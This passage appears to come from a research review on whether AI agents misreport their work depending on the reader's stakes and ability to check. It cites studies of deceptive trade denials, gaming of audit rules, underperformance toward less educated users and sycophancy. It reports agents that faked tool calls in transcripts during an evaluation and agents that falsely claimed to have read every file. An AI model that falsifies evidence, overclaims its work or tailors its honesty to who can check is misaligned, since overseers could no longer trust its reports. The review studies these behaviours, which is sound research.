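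### Experiments that change the reader

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) comes closest to testing whether models respond to what a reader can find out. It uses a stock-trading scenario like those used in earlier research on deception. A model plays an investment manager, receives an inside tip and can trade on it. Later it has to tell its own manager whether it did.

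A model can give a false answer in such a test without trying to mislead anyone. Language models often choose each word at random from a range of likely ones, so even a model that strongly favours the truth will occasionally give a false answer. To account for this, Shkolnikov looks at the score the model gives each possible answer. A model might also favour false answers for no strategic reason. To test for this, Shkolnikov compares false denials of a trade that took place, which protect the gains, with false admissions of a trade that didn't, where there are no gains to protect.

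Other interventions change what the manager knows, for example by varying her record of the trade or whether she reads the report. Shkolnikov reports direct evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer. The paper also finds cases where behaviour looked deceptive but the mechanism that would make it deceptive was absent. The experiments used two families of open-weight models in a fictional role, so they show that this sensitivity can exist but not how common it is in ordinary work.

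*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines how a reviewer chooses what to check. In it, a model makes a choice, such as between two job candidates, and then rates how much each factor influenced that choice. A verifier can test a factor by changing it and seeing whether the model's choice changes. If replacing "White man" with "Asian woman" makes no difference, the candidate's identity didn't drive the choice.

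The verifier has the resources to test only some of the factors. If it tests those that the model rates as important, the model can keep an embarrassing factor from being tested by giving it a low rating. Choosing the tests without looking at the ratings prevents this. The paper's experiments found less distortion when audits didn't depend on the report, though the paper treats this as directional evidence. Similarly, if an engineer inspects only the files that an agent flags as risky, the agent can hide a problem by not flagging the file that contains it.

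*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) varied the user's apparent expertise by giving models a short biography of the person asking. On questions designed to elicit false answers, GPT-4 and Llama 3 did significantly worse when the biography described a less educated person than when given no biography. Less educated users may be less able to spot a wrong answer, so this result fits the idea that models are less reliable with readers who can't check. But the study measured accuracy on general questions, and the models weren't reporting on their own work or seeking anyone's approval.

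Apparent expertise can also make a model's report less honest. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) cites several studies in which models were more sycophantic, or readier to agree, with users who sounded certain or had a position of authority. An engineer who writes "this should be working now" may therefore be more likely to be told that it is, even when it isn't and she could easily check.

In the games from earlier sections, models responded to checks and incentives. Grok-4.1-Fast lied much more when Mahmud and colleagues removed all checks, and gpt-oss-120b bluffed more in the Confidence Game when its next fee mattered less. But both models had instructions to maximise their payoffs. In the Crawford–Sobel game, models revealed far more than a fully strategic sender would, so we can't assume that models follow such incentives wherever they exist.

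Outside these experiments, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation in July 2026. According to an investigation by the research organisation METR, which Smyth and colleagues cite, agents that expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts tried out ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. These agents responded to an expected check by falsifying the evidence instead of reporting more honestly. We can't tell from this incident what they would have reported to a less careful reader.

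None of these studies separately varies a reader's stakes and ability to check when an agent reports on its own work, and no published experiment seems to do so.

### Innocent explanations

An agent could misreport its work because it has lost track of what it did, so Smyth and colleagues made sure that each task's files would fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The files for the security audit took up only 3.5% of the smallest window among the commercial models. Yet in one audit, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of the 100 files, missed all four planted defects and said it had read the full source code.

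An agent may not accurately recall everything that fits in its context window, and the proof task took up as much as 76% of the window, not counting what the agent wrote. Smyth and colleagues also can't rule out that context limits affected the open-weight models. Memory could therefore explain a wrong count or a few forgotten files in the longer tasks, but it is a poor explanation for an agent that opens one file and claims to have opened 240.

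Agents that delegate may not know what their helpers left out. In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents, additional copies of the agent that each do part of the work. Requiring subagents raised the share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report from 80.7% to 93.8%. But it also cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, so the total number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183. The reviews that remained incomplete may also have been the hardest to report accurately.

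Habits of summary writing probably explain more of the misleading reporting than how much the reader checks. Claude Opus 5 and Grok-4.6 both left many reviews incomplete, but Opus 5's misleading reports always contained an explicit false claim, while Grok-4.6's usually didn't mention the gap. Such consistent differences look more like styles acquired in training than calculations about each reader. GPT-5.6-terra wrote in one report that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, although it had never opened 85 of them.

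In the proof task, some agents seem to have described the proof they expected instead of the one they were given. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model only the defective proof, it sometimes restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved it. In the same reports, it wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The researchers suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it without checking the text.

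A model could also answer readers differently because of how they word their requests, regardless of whether they can check what it says. A manager who asks "Is it done?" invites a short reply, which leaves out warnings. An engineer who asks about a particular function is likely to get a longer reply that mentions which tests the model skipped. The manager would still end up less well informed, but he could fix this by asking for the warnings. If the model were responding to his inability to check, it might leave them out even then, or make something up.

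### What would separate the explanations

An experiment would need to describe at least four readers, because describing only an engineer and a manager would change stakes, ability to check and vocabulary all at once. The other two could be a shop owner who depends on an online checkout but can't read code, and a hobbyist who enjoys reading code and loses little if it fails.

| Reader | Stakes | Likely to check | If the agent seeks approval | If the agent overclaims by habit | If the agent takes more care where errors do harm |
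|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | High | Yes | Mostly honest | Overclaims | Mostly honest |
| Shop owner | High | No | Overclaims | Overclaims | Mostly honest |
| Hobbyist | Low | Yes | Mostly honest | Overclaims | Less careful |
| Manager | Low | No | Overclaims | Overclaims | Less careful |

An agent that was honest with the engineer but not with the manager could be responding to either the stakes or the checks. Its reports to the shop owner and the hobbyist would show which. To rule out differences in vocabulary, the researchers could use identical requests except for one sentence about what a failure would mean and another about whether anyone would inspect the record.

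OverclaimBench would suit such a test because it compares reports with a record of what the agent did. Suppose agents falsely claimed to have finished 50% of incomplete reviews for readers who won't check and 40% for readers who will. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference would take about 385 incomplete reviews for each kind of reader. With about 68% of reviews left incomplete, the test would need roughly 570 runs for each kind of reader, slightly fewer than the 600 per condition in the experiment on subagents. A larger set of tasks would also help, since repeated runs of five tasks provide little evidence about other tasks.

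The warning about inspection might also make agents open more files. Fewer reviews would then be incomplete, and the remaining incomplete ones might be unusual, as in the experiment on subagents. The researchers should therefore also report misleading claims as a share of all runs.
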